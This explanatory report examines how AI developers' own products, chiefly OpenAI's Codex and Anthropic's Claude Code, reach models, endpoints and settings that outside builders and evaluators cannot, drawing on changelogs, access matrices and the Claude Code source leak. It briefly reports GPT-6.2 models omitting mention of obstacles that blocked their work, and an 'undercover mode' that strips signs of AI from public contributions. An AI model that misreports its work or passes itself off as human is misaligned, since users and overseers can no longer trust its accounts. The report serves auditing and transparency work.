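# Privileged access by AI developers' own products to non-public model interfaces

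## Models, interfaces and the four groups who use them

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell other businesses access to the models and also sell their own products that run on them. These products can sometimes use models or interfaces that the paying businesses cannot. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI released a small coding model, GPT-5-Codex-Mini, that people could use only through OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Reverse engineering Codex CLI to get GPT-5-Codex-Mini to draw me a pelican*, found that Codex reached the model through a network address that OpenAI had not documented for the public.

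In that case OpenAI was the developer, the company that trained the model and controls it. Codex was a first-party product, an application that the developer builds on its own model and sells. Anyone who wanted to put GPT-5-Codex-Mini into their own software was an outside builder and had to wait. This is an access difference, which means that two groups can do different things with what the developer presents as the same model or model family. Many access differences are harmless, and knowing what happens between a typed request and an answer helps to identify the ones that are not.

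### One request, from application to answer

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) follows a request through Codex in detail. In his example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The request goes first to the harness, the software around a model that supplies instructions, tools and memory and runs the loop in which the model acts. The Codex harness runs on the user's own machine. It supplements the user's one-sentence request with standing instructions for the particular model, a list of tools, a note on which folders the model may write to and when to ask permission, and the name of the folder the user is working in. In OpenAI's arrangement, the text most people would call the system prompt comes from two places. Codex supplies the instructions and the tool list, which anyone can read because the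 code is public. OpenAI's server then adds a system message that outranks everything else in the prompt and that the harness cannot change.

The harness sends all this to an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests to a model. Codex has two ways to identify who is paying OpenAI for the work. A customer can use an API (application programming interface) key, a secret string that identifies their account, and OpenAI charges its standard rates for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Customers can also log in with an ordinary ChatGPT account, in which case the work counts against their subscription. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for Codex users, the choice also determines which data-retention rules apply, and some features do not work with a key.

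The two logins also lead to different endpoints. In *Codex CLI's Two Worlds*, Vaughan (2026) traced requests made with an API key to the public API, the documented endpoints that any paying customer may use under standard terms. Requests made with a ChatGPT login went to a separate address on ChatGPT's servers, the same one Willison had come across. So two people can run the same program and select the same model name but use different channels. A channel is a particular combination of product or endpoint, account type and settings.

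The model, at the far end, consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that are fixed by training and turn incoming tokens into new ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls models like these closed-weight, because OpenAI keeps their weights on machines it controls. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought. Codex receives a readable summary of this reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can open. The harness returns the block with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the user having read it.

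In Bolin's example, the model first produces a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A single turn can involve hundreds of these calls. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

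To add safeguards, a developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, write a prohibition into its instructions, or run a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. All of these change what users can get from the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also make it harder to judge what the model could do without them. For that reason, some testers get a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse.

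### Who reaches what

An interface is any route by which software or a person can use or examine a model. A non-public interface is one that the developer leaves undocumented or reserves for its own staff, products or chosen partners. The four groups considered here are the developer's staff, the developer's own products, outside builders and outside evaluators. Outside evaluators are people or organizations independent of the developer who test its models or review its safety practices. The table shows the usual position of each group, though individual cases differ.

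| Group | Models | Interfaces and controls | Usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Released models, unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Weights, source code, training data, monitoring systems and raw chains of thought, according to the person's job | Whatever the job does not call for |
| First-party products | Released models, sometimes days or weeks before the public API has them | Public and non-public endpoints, subscription billing, some extra tools and speed settings | Models still in internal testing |
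| Outside builders | Models in the public API | Documented endpoints and settings at listed prices; their own prompts, logs and harness | Weights, raw chains of thought, control of the server's system message |
| Outside evaluators | Released models, and unreleased ones by agreement | Mostly questions and answers; for some, raw chains of thought or models without refusals; for a few, internal systems | Weights and details of the model's architecture |

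The row for staff is based largely on what OpenAI has offered to outsiders. In November 2026 it promised four outside organisations some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. But staff do not have unrestricted access to every model. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that it had given to staff only for limited and monitored use. The company paused access when the model behaved in unwanted ways.

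First-party products also differ in which models they offer. Notebookcheck reported that, in September 2026, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra in Codex and in Work, OpenAI's product for research and documents, but not in regular chat. The Pro plan added it to chat, with a weekly cap on messages. Claims about what "ChatGPT" can access therefore need to specify the channel.

Outside builders sometimes get more access than the table suggests. The software company Docker has an agent that signs in with a customer's ChatGPT account and sends requests to the Codex address on ChatGPT's servers. Docker's *ChatGPT (OpenAI account)* openly explains how to set this up. The endpoint looked private in November 2025, but Docker's agent was using it by the following year.

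Access varies more among outside evaluators than within the other three groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* found at the start of 2026 that in most outside evaluations, the tester could only send queries and observe the outputs. But for a pilot exercise that February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by October, six METR employees had hardware, office space and access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams, but could not see the model's architecture.

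People who write about audits usually sort access by depth. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a tester with black-box access can only send questions and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the ability to train the model further. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) places a company's own teams at the white-box end and outside researchers and ordinary users at the black-box end.

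This scale suits evaluators but is not much help in comparing products, because it measures access to a model's internals. Codex can get a model earlier and at a lower price than a rival tool without getting any more access to its internals. Publications also apply the labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes a company that runs someone else's model as grey-box because it holds the prompts and logs. Charnock and colleagues would class the same company's access to the model as black-box. A claim of "grey-box access" is therefore not very informative without a list of what the user can obtain.

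### Model, settings or harness

Suppose Codex does a job better than a rival coding tool that runs, or seems to run, on the same OpenAI model. The better result can come from a different model, different settings on the same model, or a better harness, and these have different implications. OpenAI may have kept something back, but people often jump to that conclusion.

A different model means different weights. A developer can train a finished model further on a narrower kind of work, producing a fine-tuned variant whose name may barely differ from the original's. GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, was a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had optimised further for coding in Codex. ChatGPT subscribers had it at launch, and OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) records that customers with API keys got it eight days later. Willison, in *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex* (2025), first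 called it fine-tuned but withdrew the term because OpenAI had said only "version", and an outsider cannot settle the point without the weights. OpenAI did make clear that GPT-5-Codex had its own snapshot, which it meant to update regularly, and that is enough to treat it as a separate model.

Settings are the choices that the developer's servers apply to a model without changing its weights. They include how long the model may reason, how much text it can take in at once, how fast it runs and whether a classifier checks its answers. *Codex CLI Authentication* (Vaughan, 2026) listed a "fast mode" that came with a ChatGPT login but not with a key. This difference in settings may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's documentation for the public API also lists a priority processing option. An outside builder may therefore be able to buy something close to fast mode under another name,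 but measurements are needed to show how close the two are.

If outsiders cannot select the model or the setting, that is always a difference in access, because they cannot recreate the model's weights or change a setting on the developer's server. A harness is software that outsiders can also write, so it creates a difference in access only if they cannot build the same one. If OpenAI's engineers have simply written better instructions and tools than a rival has, there is no difference in access, because the rival can do the same.

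Outside developers can mostly use the same agent and protocol as OpenAI's own Codex products. Codex's code is open source, and since October 2025 OpenAI has offered a kit for putting the same agent inside other software, which its Codex *Changelog* announced for paid ChatGPT plans. A conference talk that AI Engineer wrote up in 2026 described outside applications that use the same protocol as the Codex app, and a plugin that runs Codex inside Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool.

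Part of a harness may depend on a service that only the developer runs. For example, Codex cloud, which works on tasks on OpenAI's machines, requires a ChatGPT login. The endpoint may also restrict what it accepts. Willison had the full source code, but when his modified version sent a request without the usual Codex instructions, the server rejected the instructions as invalid. He could add his own text only alongside OpenAI's.

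The fit between model and harness is harder to classify. In November 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex as a model for use in Codex "or Codex-like harnesses". A builder whose tool works quite differently may therefore get worse results from the same endpoint at the same settings. On a strict reading this is not a difference in access, since the builder is free to copy Codex. But OpenAI still has an advantage, because it chose the design and knew about it while the model was in training, and that advantage seems likely to persist.

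Instructions can be either part of the harness or a setting. The text that Codex sends from the user's machine is part of the harness, and a competitor can copy it word for word. The system message that OpenAI's server adds is a setting.

Users can separate the three by changing one thing at a time. Bolin notes that they can point Codex at any endpoint that follows the same protocol. If the results change with the endpoint while the harness stays the same, the cause is the model or its settings. A difference that appears when only the harness changes may just reflect better engineering by the developer.

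### Five questions about a difference

Anyone who suspects a difference in access has to establish whether it exists and how large it is. OpenAI's own changelog shows that there was a difference when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model in Codex on the first day, while customers with API keys had to stay on GPT-5.2-Codex. The size of the difference depends on how much better the new model was at the work in question and how long API customers had to wait for it.

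The delay in API access would most obviously harm a small company with a competing coding tool, though not every competitor was in the same position. Cursor, an outside code editor, had the model after four days. An outside evaluator who needs to run thousands of tests through the API would also have had to wait.

OpenAI cited safety as its reason for opening the API to a small set of customers before the rest. This was the first model it had treated as a "high security capability" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Safety is a serious reason, but anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could already use the model in Codex, so OpenAI would also need to show that the API added some risk that Codex did not. Automated use at high volume might be one such risk, and the freedom to remove the Codex instructions might be another. OpenAI mentioned neither in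 the changelog.

The fifth question is whether the developer has disclosed the privileged access. In this case it had, on a public page with dates, which is the only reason the other four questions are this easy to ask.

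## Listing what the developer's own products can reach

OpenAI's dated notes made the GPT-5.3-Codex difference easy to find. Most differences are harder to find, because developers spread the facts over several pages meant for different customers. An inventory puts those facts side by side and shows where closer inspection or testing would be worthwhile. Anyone can make one, because it uses only published material.

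### From pages to a matrix

A quick way to start is to compare the model lists for a developer's product and its public API on the same day and note every model that appears in only one. Release notes and API changelogs give the release dates. Pricing pages and their footnotes often include speed settings, approval requirements and exceptions that the announcements leave out. The terms of service state what customers may do with the product and with the API. The system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks, may describe safeguards that apply to only one of the two.

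Whoever makes the inventory should save dated copies of all the pages used, because developers rewrite them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) now opens with a note of 24 April that the model is in the API, but further down, in the original text of 23 April, API access is still described as coming "very soon". OpenAI also changed the system card on 24 April to describe extra safeguards, so a copy saved a week later cannot show what the company told customers on launch day.

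The results go into an access matrix, a table with one column for each channel. For OpenAI, the useful columns are ChatGPT, Codex with a ChatGPT login, Codex with an API key, and the public API. Google's columns would include the Gemini app and the Gemini API, Anthropic's would include Claude Code and the Claude API, and xAI's would include the Grok app and the xAI API. Microsoft and Amazon resell OpenAI's models through their cloud services, so each needs its own column.

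Ten rows cover most of what matters: model version, release date, context length (how much text the model can take in at once), reasoning settings, tools, speed tier, rate limits, visible outputs, price and permitted use. Visible outputs are easy to forget, but some evaluators rely on log probabilities (the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens), and GPT-6 Astra does not give these to API customers.

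Each entry also needs a grade. An entry is documented if the developer states it on one of its own pages, and observed if someone outside used the channel and recorded what happened. It is inferred if it rests on other entries, on the absence of an entry, or on someone else's account of a page. Documentation is the best evidence of what a developer means to offer, while observation is better evidence of what worked on a given day. If the two conflict, both belong in the cell. Most mistakes come from inferences. Willison, for example, recorded an inference as if OpenAI had documented it when he called GPT-5-Codex a fine-tuned model, a term he later withdrew.

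OpenAI keeps dated changelogs for both Codex and the API, so the differences between the two are easy to list. A developer that publishes less will look more even-handed in a matrix because more of its cells will be blank.

### GPT-5.5 in Codex and the API

On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex but not to API customers. It explained that API deployments "require different safeguards" and that it was working with partners and customers on the requirements for serving the model at scale. API customers got access the next day.

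Even on that day, people could use GPT-5.5 in other software. *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* (Willison, 2026) describes a plugin for Willison's own command-line tool. The plugin uses the login that Codex stores on the user's machine to send any prompt the user chooses to the Codex endpoint. In November 2025, Willison had thought it "somewhat impolite" to reverse-engineer that endpoint directly, and had modified Codex instead.

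OpenAI's attitude had changed. On 30 March Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, posted that the company wanted people to use Codex and their ChatGPT subscription wherever they liked, and named several outside tools, including OpenCode and Pi. The programmer Jeremy Howard later asked whether OpenAI officially supported those tools' use of the endpoint. Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw and a recent OpenAI hire, replied that OpenAI subscriptions were officially supported. By contrast, Anthropic had blocked OpenClaw from using Anthropic subscriptions in this way.

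Willison's term "semi-official" is about right. Staff had given permission publicly, but not by contract. In *The Codex Subscription API*, Vaughan (2026) warned that the endpoint had no service guarantee and that OpenAI could change it without notice. He also doubted that the permission covered people who pool many accounts behind one server. The fair entry for April 2026 is "undocumented, use by other tools permitted by staff", though "private" would have been reasonable five months earlier.

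The open endpoint weakens OpenAI's safety reason but doesn't eliminate it. Subscriptions cap how much anyone can send, and Vaughan reports limits of 15 to 80 GPT-5.5 messages per five hours on the Plus plan and up to 1,600 on the most expensive one. OpenAI's phrase "at scale" suggests volume was part of the concern, and the company described additional safeguards when it opened the API. This evidence makes the safety reason believable for a one-day wait, but it would be much weaker support for a month-long one.

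The matrix below shows GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026. D stands for documented, O for observed and I for inferred.

| | Codex with a ChatGPT login | Another tool on the Codex endpoint | Public API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5.5 (D) | GPT-5.5 (O) | GPT-5.5 (D), with the same weights as in Codex (I) |
| Release date | 23 April (D) | 23 April (O) | 24 April (D) |
| Context length | 400,000 tokens (D) | 400,000 tokens (I) | 1 million tokens (D) |
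| Reasoning settings | Choice of levels (D) | Default and extra-high both worked (O) | Choice of levels, medium by default (D) |
| Tools | Those in the Codex harness (D) | Those the other tool supplies (I) | Web search, computer use, hosted shell and others (D) |
| Speed tier | Fast mode, 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the cost (D) | Unknown | Priority processing for 2.5 times the price (D) |
| Rate limits | Messages per five hours, by plan (I) | The same allowance (I) | By the account's usage tier (D) |
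| Visible outputs | Summary of the reasoning (D) | Summary of the reasoning (I) | Summary of the reasoning (I) |
| Price | Included in the plan, up to its limits (D) | Charged to the same plan (O) | $5 per million tokens in, $30 out (D) |
| Permitted use | Terms of the ChatGPT plan (D) | Allowed in staff posts (D) | Standard API terms (D) |

Codex had the model a day earlier, but API customers could give it two and a half times as much text, so a builder working on very large codebases might well have preferred the API. Listing the speed tier as unknown is also a legitimate result, and more useful than a guess.

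### The forms a difference takes

**Earlier release** is the easiest form of privileged access to document. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements and changelogs, except the Codex date for GPT-5.2-Codex, which comes from TestingCatalog (2025).

| Model | In Codex | In the public API | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | 8 days |
| GPT-5-Codex-Mini | 7 or 8 November 2025 | No entry | – |
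| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 12 February 2026 | No entry | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | None |

The long waits all involve models that OpenAI made specially for coding. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* reported that, according to Huet, OpenAI merged the coding line into its main model with GPT-5.4. From then on, the delays in the table are at most a day. This is consistent with OpenAI opening the API sooner for general models than for models built around its own product, but there are too few releases to prove it.

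**An exclusive model** is one that outside builders never get. GPT-5-Codex-Mini was probably one. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5-Codex-Mini, a cost-efficient coding model for developers* (2025) reported that API support was coming soon, which would have made it an ordinary early release. But OpenAI's API changelog has no entry for the model in the following year. API customers probably lost very little, because the changelog lists a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, on 13 November 2025, less than a week after the original reached Codex. Willison was still justified in calling Codex "a privileged application" that week, since it had the model and could charge usage to a ChatGPT account, neither of which the public API offered.

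GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark stayed exclusive for longer. OpenAI designed this small model to generate more than 1,000 tokens per second and ran it on specialised hardware from the chip company Cerebras. At launch, OpenAI offered Spark to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in Codex and to a small set of "design partners" through the API. In April it still listed Spark as a Codex model for Pro subscribers. Scarce hardware is the likely reason for the restriction, since OpenAI cited it when giving Spark a separate rate limit and warned of queues at busy times.

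A current candidate for the list is GPT-6.2 Astra for Law, a configuration of the model for lawyers. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI's rate card listed it for approved business customers in Codex and Work. The API changelog up to 24 November has entries for healthcare configurations of the same model but none for law. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the law configuration beats ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of legal assignments, so companies that build legal software on the API have a reason to ask about it. The entry can be graded only as inferred, because OpenAI may supply the configuration to some API customers by private agreement.

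A developer can remove the difference in access created by **an undocumented endpoint** by letting others use it or by offering a documented equivalent. OpenAI has done some of each. Its Agents API, in public beta since 10 September 2026, lets outside builders run agents in a Codex harness that OpenAI manages. They no longer need the Codex endpoint to get that harness, but they still need it if they want their users to pay with a ChatGPT subscription.

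**A reserved tool or setting** is harder to establish, because OpenAI's announcements often don't say whether a feature belongs to the model, the server or the harness. InfoQ (2026) described an experimental feature that arrived in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. When a long task fills the model's context, the usual remedy is compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation. With the new feature, the agent also keeps notes from one context to the next and can search earlier contexts. OpenAI's API changelog lists several other controls for long tasks with Astra, but not this one. That suggests the feature is reserved for Codex, but a builder might be able to copy it from the public Codex code, so the inference needs checking before anyone repeats it.

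A case from November 2026 is more relevant to safety. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reported that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex that reduce these omissions. API customers get the same models but have to write such instructions themselves. They can copy OpenAI's text only if it is in the harness and not in the server's system message.

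OpenAI brought one speed setting to its own products first and another to the API first. Fast mode, which Vaughan had found unavailable with API keys, came to the API on 30 July, when it replaced priority processing. The faster Ultrafast mode started in the API in August, as a preview for selected customers, and reached subscribers on the $200 Pro plan only in November, with GPT-6.2.

**Price** has to be compared across two units, because OpenAI charges many business users of Codex in credits and API customers in dollars. On 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 200 credits per million input tokens and 1,000 per million output tokens in Codex, against $8 and $40 in the API. That is 25 credits to the dollar. The ratio is the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the standard rates do not favour Codex on any one of these models more than the others. A general discount would have to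 come from the price of a credit or the usage included in a plan.

The exceptions are in the notes around the rates:

- Enterprise customers who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT pay no surcharge for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. The API's standard prices for GPT-6.1 Sol apply only up to that length.
- Codex does not charge for cache writes, which store repeated text so that the server can reuse it. API customers pay $2.50 per million tokens for them on GPT-6.1 Sol.
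- Automatic review, in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests for permission, is free in Codex with a ChatGPT login. In the Agents API it uses additional tokens that the customer pays for.

The inventory should also include differences that favour outside builders. Developers often retire models from their own products first. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but, according to its release notes, made no change to the API at the time. Six months later it set 31 August as the date for removing GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT, but kept the model available in the API and in Codex sessions that use an API key. An evaluator who wants to repeat an old test may therefore find the model only in the API.

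### Where an inventory misleads

Products are often released in stages, which a single release date doesn't show. OpenAI's API changelog dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that day that only a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, would have it at first. ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were to follow "in the coming days". The following week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* described the model as available in Work, Codex and the API. Anyone who relied on the changelog alone would date general API access several days too early.

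For each channel, it is safer to record both when the first customers got the model and when any paying customer could. GPT-5.3-Codex took 4 days to reach Cursor, the code editor VS Code and a few API customers, and 19 days to reach everyone else. GPT-5.5 had nearly 200 early-access partners before its launch, and the announcement quotes Cursor's chief executive on how it performed. Some outside builders therefore had GPT-5.5 before most of OpenAI's own subscribers.

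Administrators can also delay access. Companies and universities had to enable the GPT-6.2 models before their people could use them. Mint's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding* described a gradual rollout in Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, where business customers also had to enable the models. A model missing from one user's menu may therefore still be available to others through the same channel.

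Access also depends on location, so two testers in different countries could correctly fill in the same cell differently. In June 2025 Microsoft (2025) offered codex-mini, a small OpenAI coding model, in only two of its cloud regions, East US 2 and Sweden Central. OpenAI currently excludes workspaces that process their data in the United Arab Emirates from its preview of GPT-6.2 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and API customers who need processing in the EU cannot use Ultrafast mode with GPT-6 Astra.

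A current official page can make models seem exclusive to the developer's own products when they are not, if the page's scope is unclear. OpenAI's rate card lists four models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, as offered "only in ChatGPT Work and Codex". All four are also in the API changelog, the earliest since 22 September. The rate card covers ChatGPT plans, so "only" presumably means that subscribers cannot choose these models in ordinary chat.

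Secondary sources go stale quickly and sometimes get the figures wrong. In an article dated 24 April, Vaughan wrote that GPT-5.5 was not yet in the API. He expected a wait of four to eight weeks, citing GPT-5.4 as precedent, but OpenAI opened the API that same day and had released GPT-5.4 in its own products and the API at the same time. He also priced a typical coding session on GPT-5.5 at $13.75 "at API rates". At OpenAI's published prices, the session would cost 55 cents, with 25 cents for his 50,000 input tokens and 30 cents for his 10,000 output tokens. His figure is exactly 25 times that, so he seems to have read credits as dollars. Mint gave the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as "$8 million per input token". Such sources are useful for finding possible differences, but the numbers should come from the developer's page.

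The hardest problem to see is one name covering several versions. In OpenAI's API, chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT is currently using. Between May and November 2026, the changelog recorded six snapshots under that name. In May and June, the name stood for the latest version of Instant, ChatGPT's quick-answer model. By August, OpenAI was describing it as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. On a smaller scale, OpenAI's page for GPT-5-Codex gives one name and one price for a snapshot that changes.

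A model's speed or output can also change without new weights. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster for API customers by improving its servers. In September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, in both the API and Codex, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Someone who tested the API the day before the fix and Codex the day after could easily have mistaken the effect of the fix for a difference between the two channels. The matrix therefore needs the snapshot's identifier and the date of each observation. If the developer does not publish an identifier for both channels, one can only infer that they use the same model, even if the names match.

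## Inspecting the developer's own applications

Inspecting an application on the user's own machine can fill some of the gaps in an inventory made from published pages. The harness of a coding tool like Codex or Claude Code assembles requests locally, so it must contain or download the addresses it calls, the instructions it gives the model and the names of any optional features it requests. Anyone who has installed the tool can look for these, but they can't see what the developer's server does with the request.

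### Source code, package, requests

Published source code is the best place to start because it is readable, it comes with a history of changes, and the developer has given people permission to read it. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the code of eleven coding tools, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic does not publish the source of Claude Code, so they used a leaked copy. A similar study of thirteen open-source tools had left Claude Code out. Barbaste and colleagues also compared versions of eight tools three months apart and found that developers were moving rules about the model's behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration, so someone who reads only the prompt now misses more of those rules.

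An inspector can next examine the package that users download, which may not match the published source. For a JavaScript program such as Claude Code, a build tool merges the source files, shortens the names in them and strips the comments. Text that the program needs to work remains, including endpoint addresses, header names, prompts and lists. In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati counted 89 entries for websites that Claude Code may fetch without the user supplying an address, and 489 names of outside tools whose output it reduces to a short summary.

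Claude Code also keeps a log of each session on the user's machine. In early 2026, Stella Laurenzo used such logs to investigate complaints that the tool had got worse. InfoQ (2026) reported that she went through 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away.

Requests come last because they take more effort to record. They can also contain login details and other people's code, so a tester should use their own account and remove both before sharing anything. Unlike source code, which shows only what the application could do, requests show what it did on a particular day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes that a user could have caught by recording requests. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a value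 the program sends with its requests, from high to medium. On 26 March, a bug made the program send the server an instruction, on every turn after a long pause, to discard the model's earlier reasoning.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published source | Endpoint names, tool definitions, prompts, feature flags, comments and past versions | Whether the shipped program matches it |
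| Package | The same text as shipped, without comments | Code that the developer removed before release |
| Session files | What the model wrote and which tools it called | Most settings on the server |
| Requests | The endpoint, headers, tools, prompt and settings in use that day | Added system messages, classifiers, routing between models, the weights |

The last row matters most for access differences. For example, Claude Code's source includes a field for requesting "fake tools" from Anthropic's server, apparently to spoil the data of anyone who records the traffic to train a rival model. Vibehackers could quote the line that adds this field in *I Analyzed All 512,000 Lines of Claude Code's Leaked Source*, but had to guess how the server responded.

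### The Claude Code leak

Most of what outsiders know about Claude Code's internals comes from a packaging mistake that leaked its source code through a source map in its npm package. Build tools can produce a source map when they compress a program, so that engineers can trace a crash to the right line of the original code. Mehta (2026), in *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm*, explains that this file can contain the full text of the original files, including comments.

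Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, version 2.1.88, published there on 30 March 2026, included a source map. Aras, in *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source*, traced the mistake to the package's settings, which did not exclude the file. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X on 31 March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reported that people had copied the whole codebase to GitHub within hours. The codebase had about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

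Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, quotes a spokesperson who called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The spokesperson said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Anthropic also denied that anyone had bypassed its normal release safeguards. It withdrew the package. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

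According to Nolan, the leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights. A competitor could learn how to build a better coding tool from the leak, but not how to build Claude.

### How Anthropic keeps staff features out of the public build

Anthropic builds more than one version of Claude Code from the same source code. Many passages in that code run only if the user type is "ant", which means an Anthropic employee. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* explains that, for a public release, the build tool replaces the user type with the fixed value "external". The check then always fails, so the tool deletes the passage, along with any code that only that passage used. A second kind of build-time flag removes the code for individual features that Anthropic hasn't released.

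The source map was so revealing because it held the code from before the deletions. A normal package contains no trace of deleted passages, so nobody outside the company could have found the staff features by the methods in the table above.

Server-side flags control features whose code is in the public program. When Claude Code runs, it checks a service called GrowthBook to determine whether to switch a feature on for that user. Aras lists what the program sends to the service, including identifiers for the user, device and organisation, the subscription type and an email address. Anthropic can change the settings at any time or vary them between users. Claude Code also keeps a copy of the settings to avoid waiting, and that copy may be out of date. Two people running the same version may therefore have different features. Some features also depend on the customer's subscription or on a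 login that only Anthropic's staff have.

### Counting the checks

*How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* reports more than 291 employee checks in at least 143 files, which would be about one file in thirteen. A companion page on the same site, *Claude Code's Secret Features*, repeats the figure without an independent count, and none of the other analyses discussed here gives a count.

The site's other numbers should be treated with caution. It counts 89 build-time feature flags, while Vibehackers counts 44. It also gives more than 500 server-side flags, while The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* gives just over 60. The summary page lists controls for company-managed devices as reserved for Anthropic's staff, but the longer page describes them as used by business customers. The figure of 291 is plausible, since several readers report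 that the check appears throughout the code, but an inventory should list it as one unconfirmed count. Even a correct count would not measure privilege, because a single check might control a log message, a new tool or an extra restriction.

Other details have similar problems. Vibehackers and Mehta both found a teaser planned for 1–7 April and a launch in May, but one attached the dates to an always-on assistant called Kairos and the other to a cartoon pet. The Algorithmic Bridge found no launch dates. Quoted code with a file name and line numbers is much better evidence than a summary, especially since some of these analyses appeared on the day of the leak.

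### What Anthropic reserved for its staff

The analyses by Mehta, Aras and Vibehackers give a reasonably detailed list of what only employees had.

| Staff-only item | What it was for | Likely effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools | One changed settings and one suggested code changes in the background; the purpose of the third, "Tungsten", is unclear | Possible advantage |
| A "cli-internal" header | Unknown, since only the name is visible | Unknown |
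| A staging server | Reaching a test copy of Anthropic's service | Early access, possibly less reliable |
| Prompt dumps | Saving the program's prompts for inspection | Debugging aid |
| Instructions on honesty, checking and pushback | Correcting faults in the model's behaviour | Probable advantage |
| A limit on the length of answers | Saving tokens | A disadvantage, as it turned out |
| Extra checks on shell commands | Vetting commands that reach the network or cloud services | Burden |
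| "Undercover mode" | Removing Anthropic's codenames and signs of AI from public contributions | Protection for Anthropic's secrets |

The header was one of 15 that Mehta found in a list of optional API features. Others covered a million-token context, reasoning effort and fast mode, and he identified three more as unreleased. A feature on this list is not necessarily exclusive to Claude Code. Anyone can check by searching Anthropic's public API documentation for the same name, which would have quickly shown that reasoning effort was not exclusive.

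Undercover mode attracted the most attention, although it has little to do with access, because it does not give Anthropic's engineers a better model than anyone else has. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes the developer Alex Kim, who thought it reasonable to hide codenames but objected, on behalf of the people who maintain open-source projects, to an AI pretending to be human.

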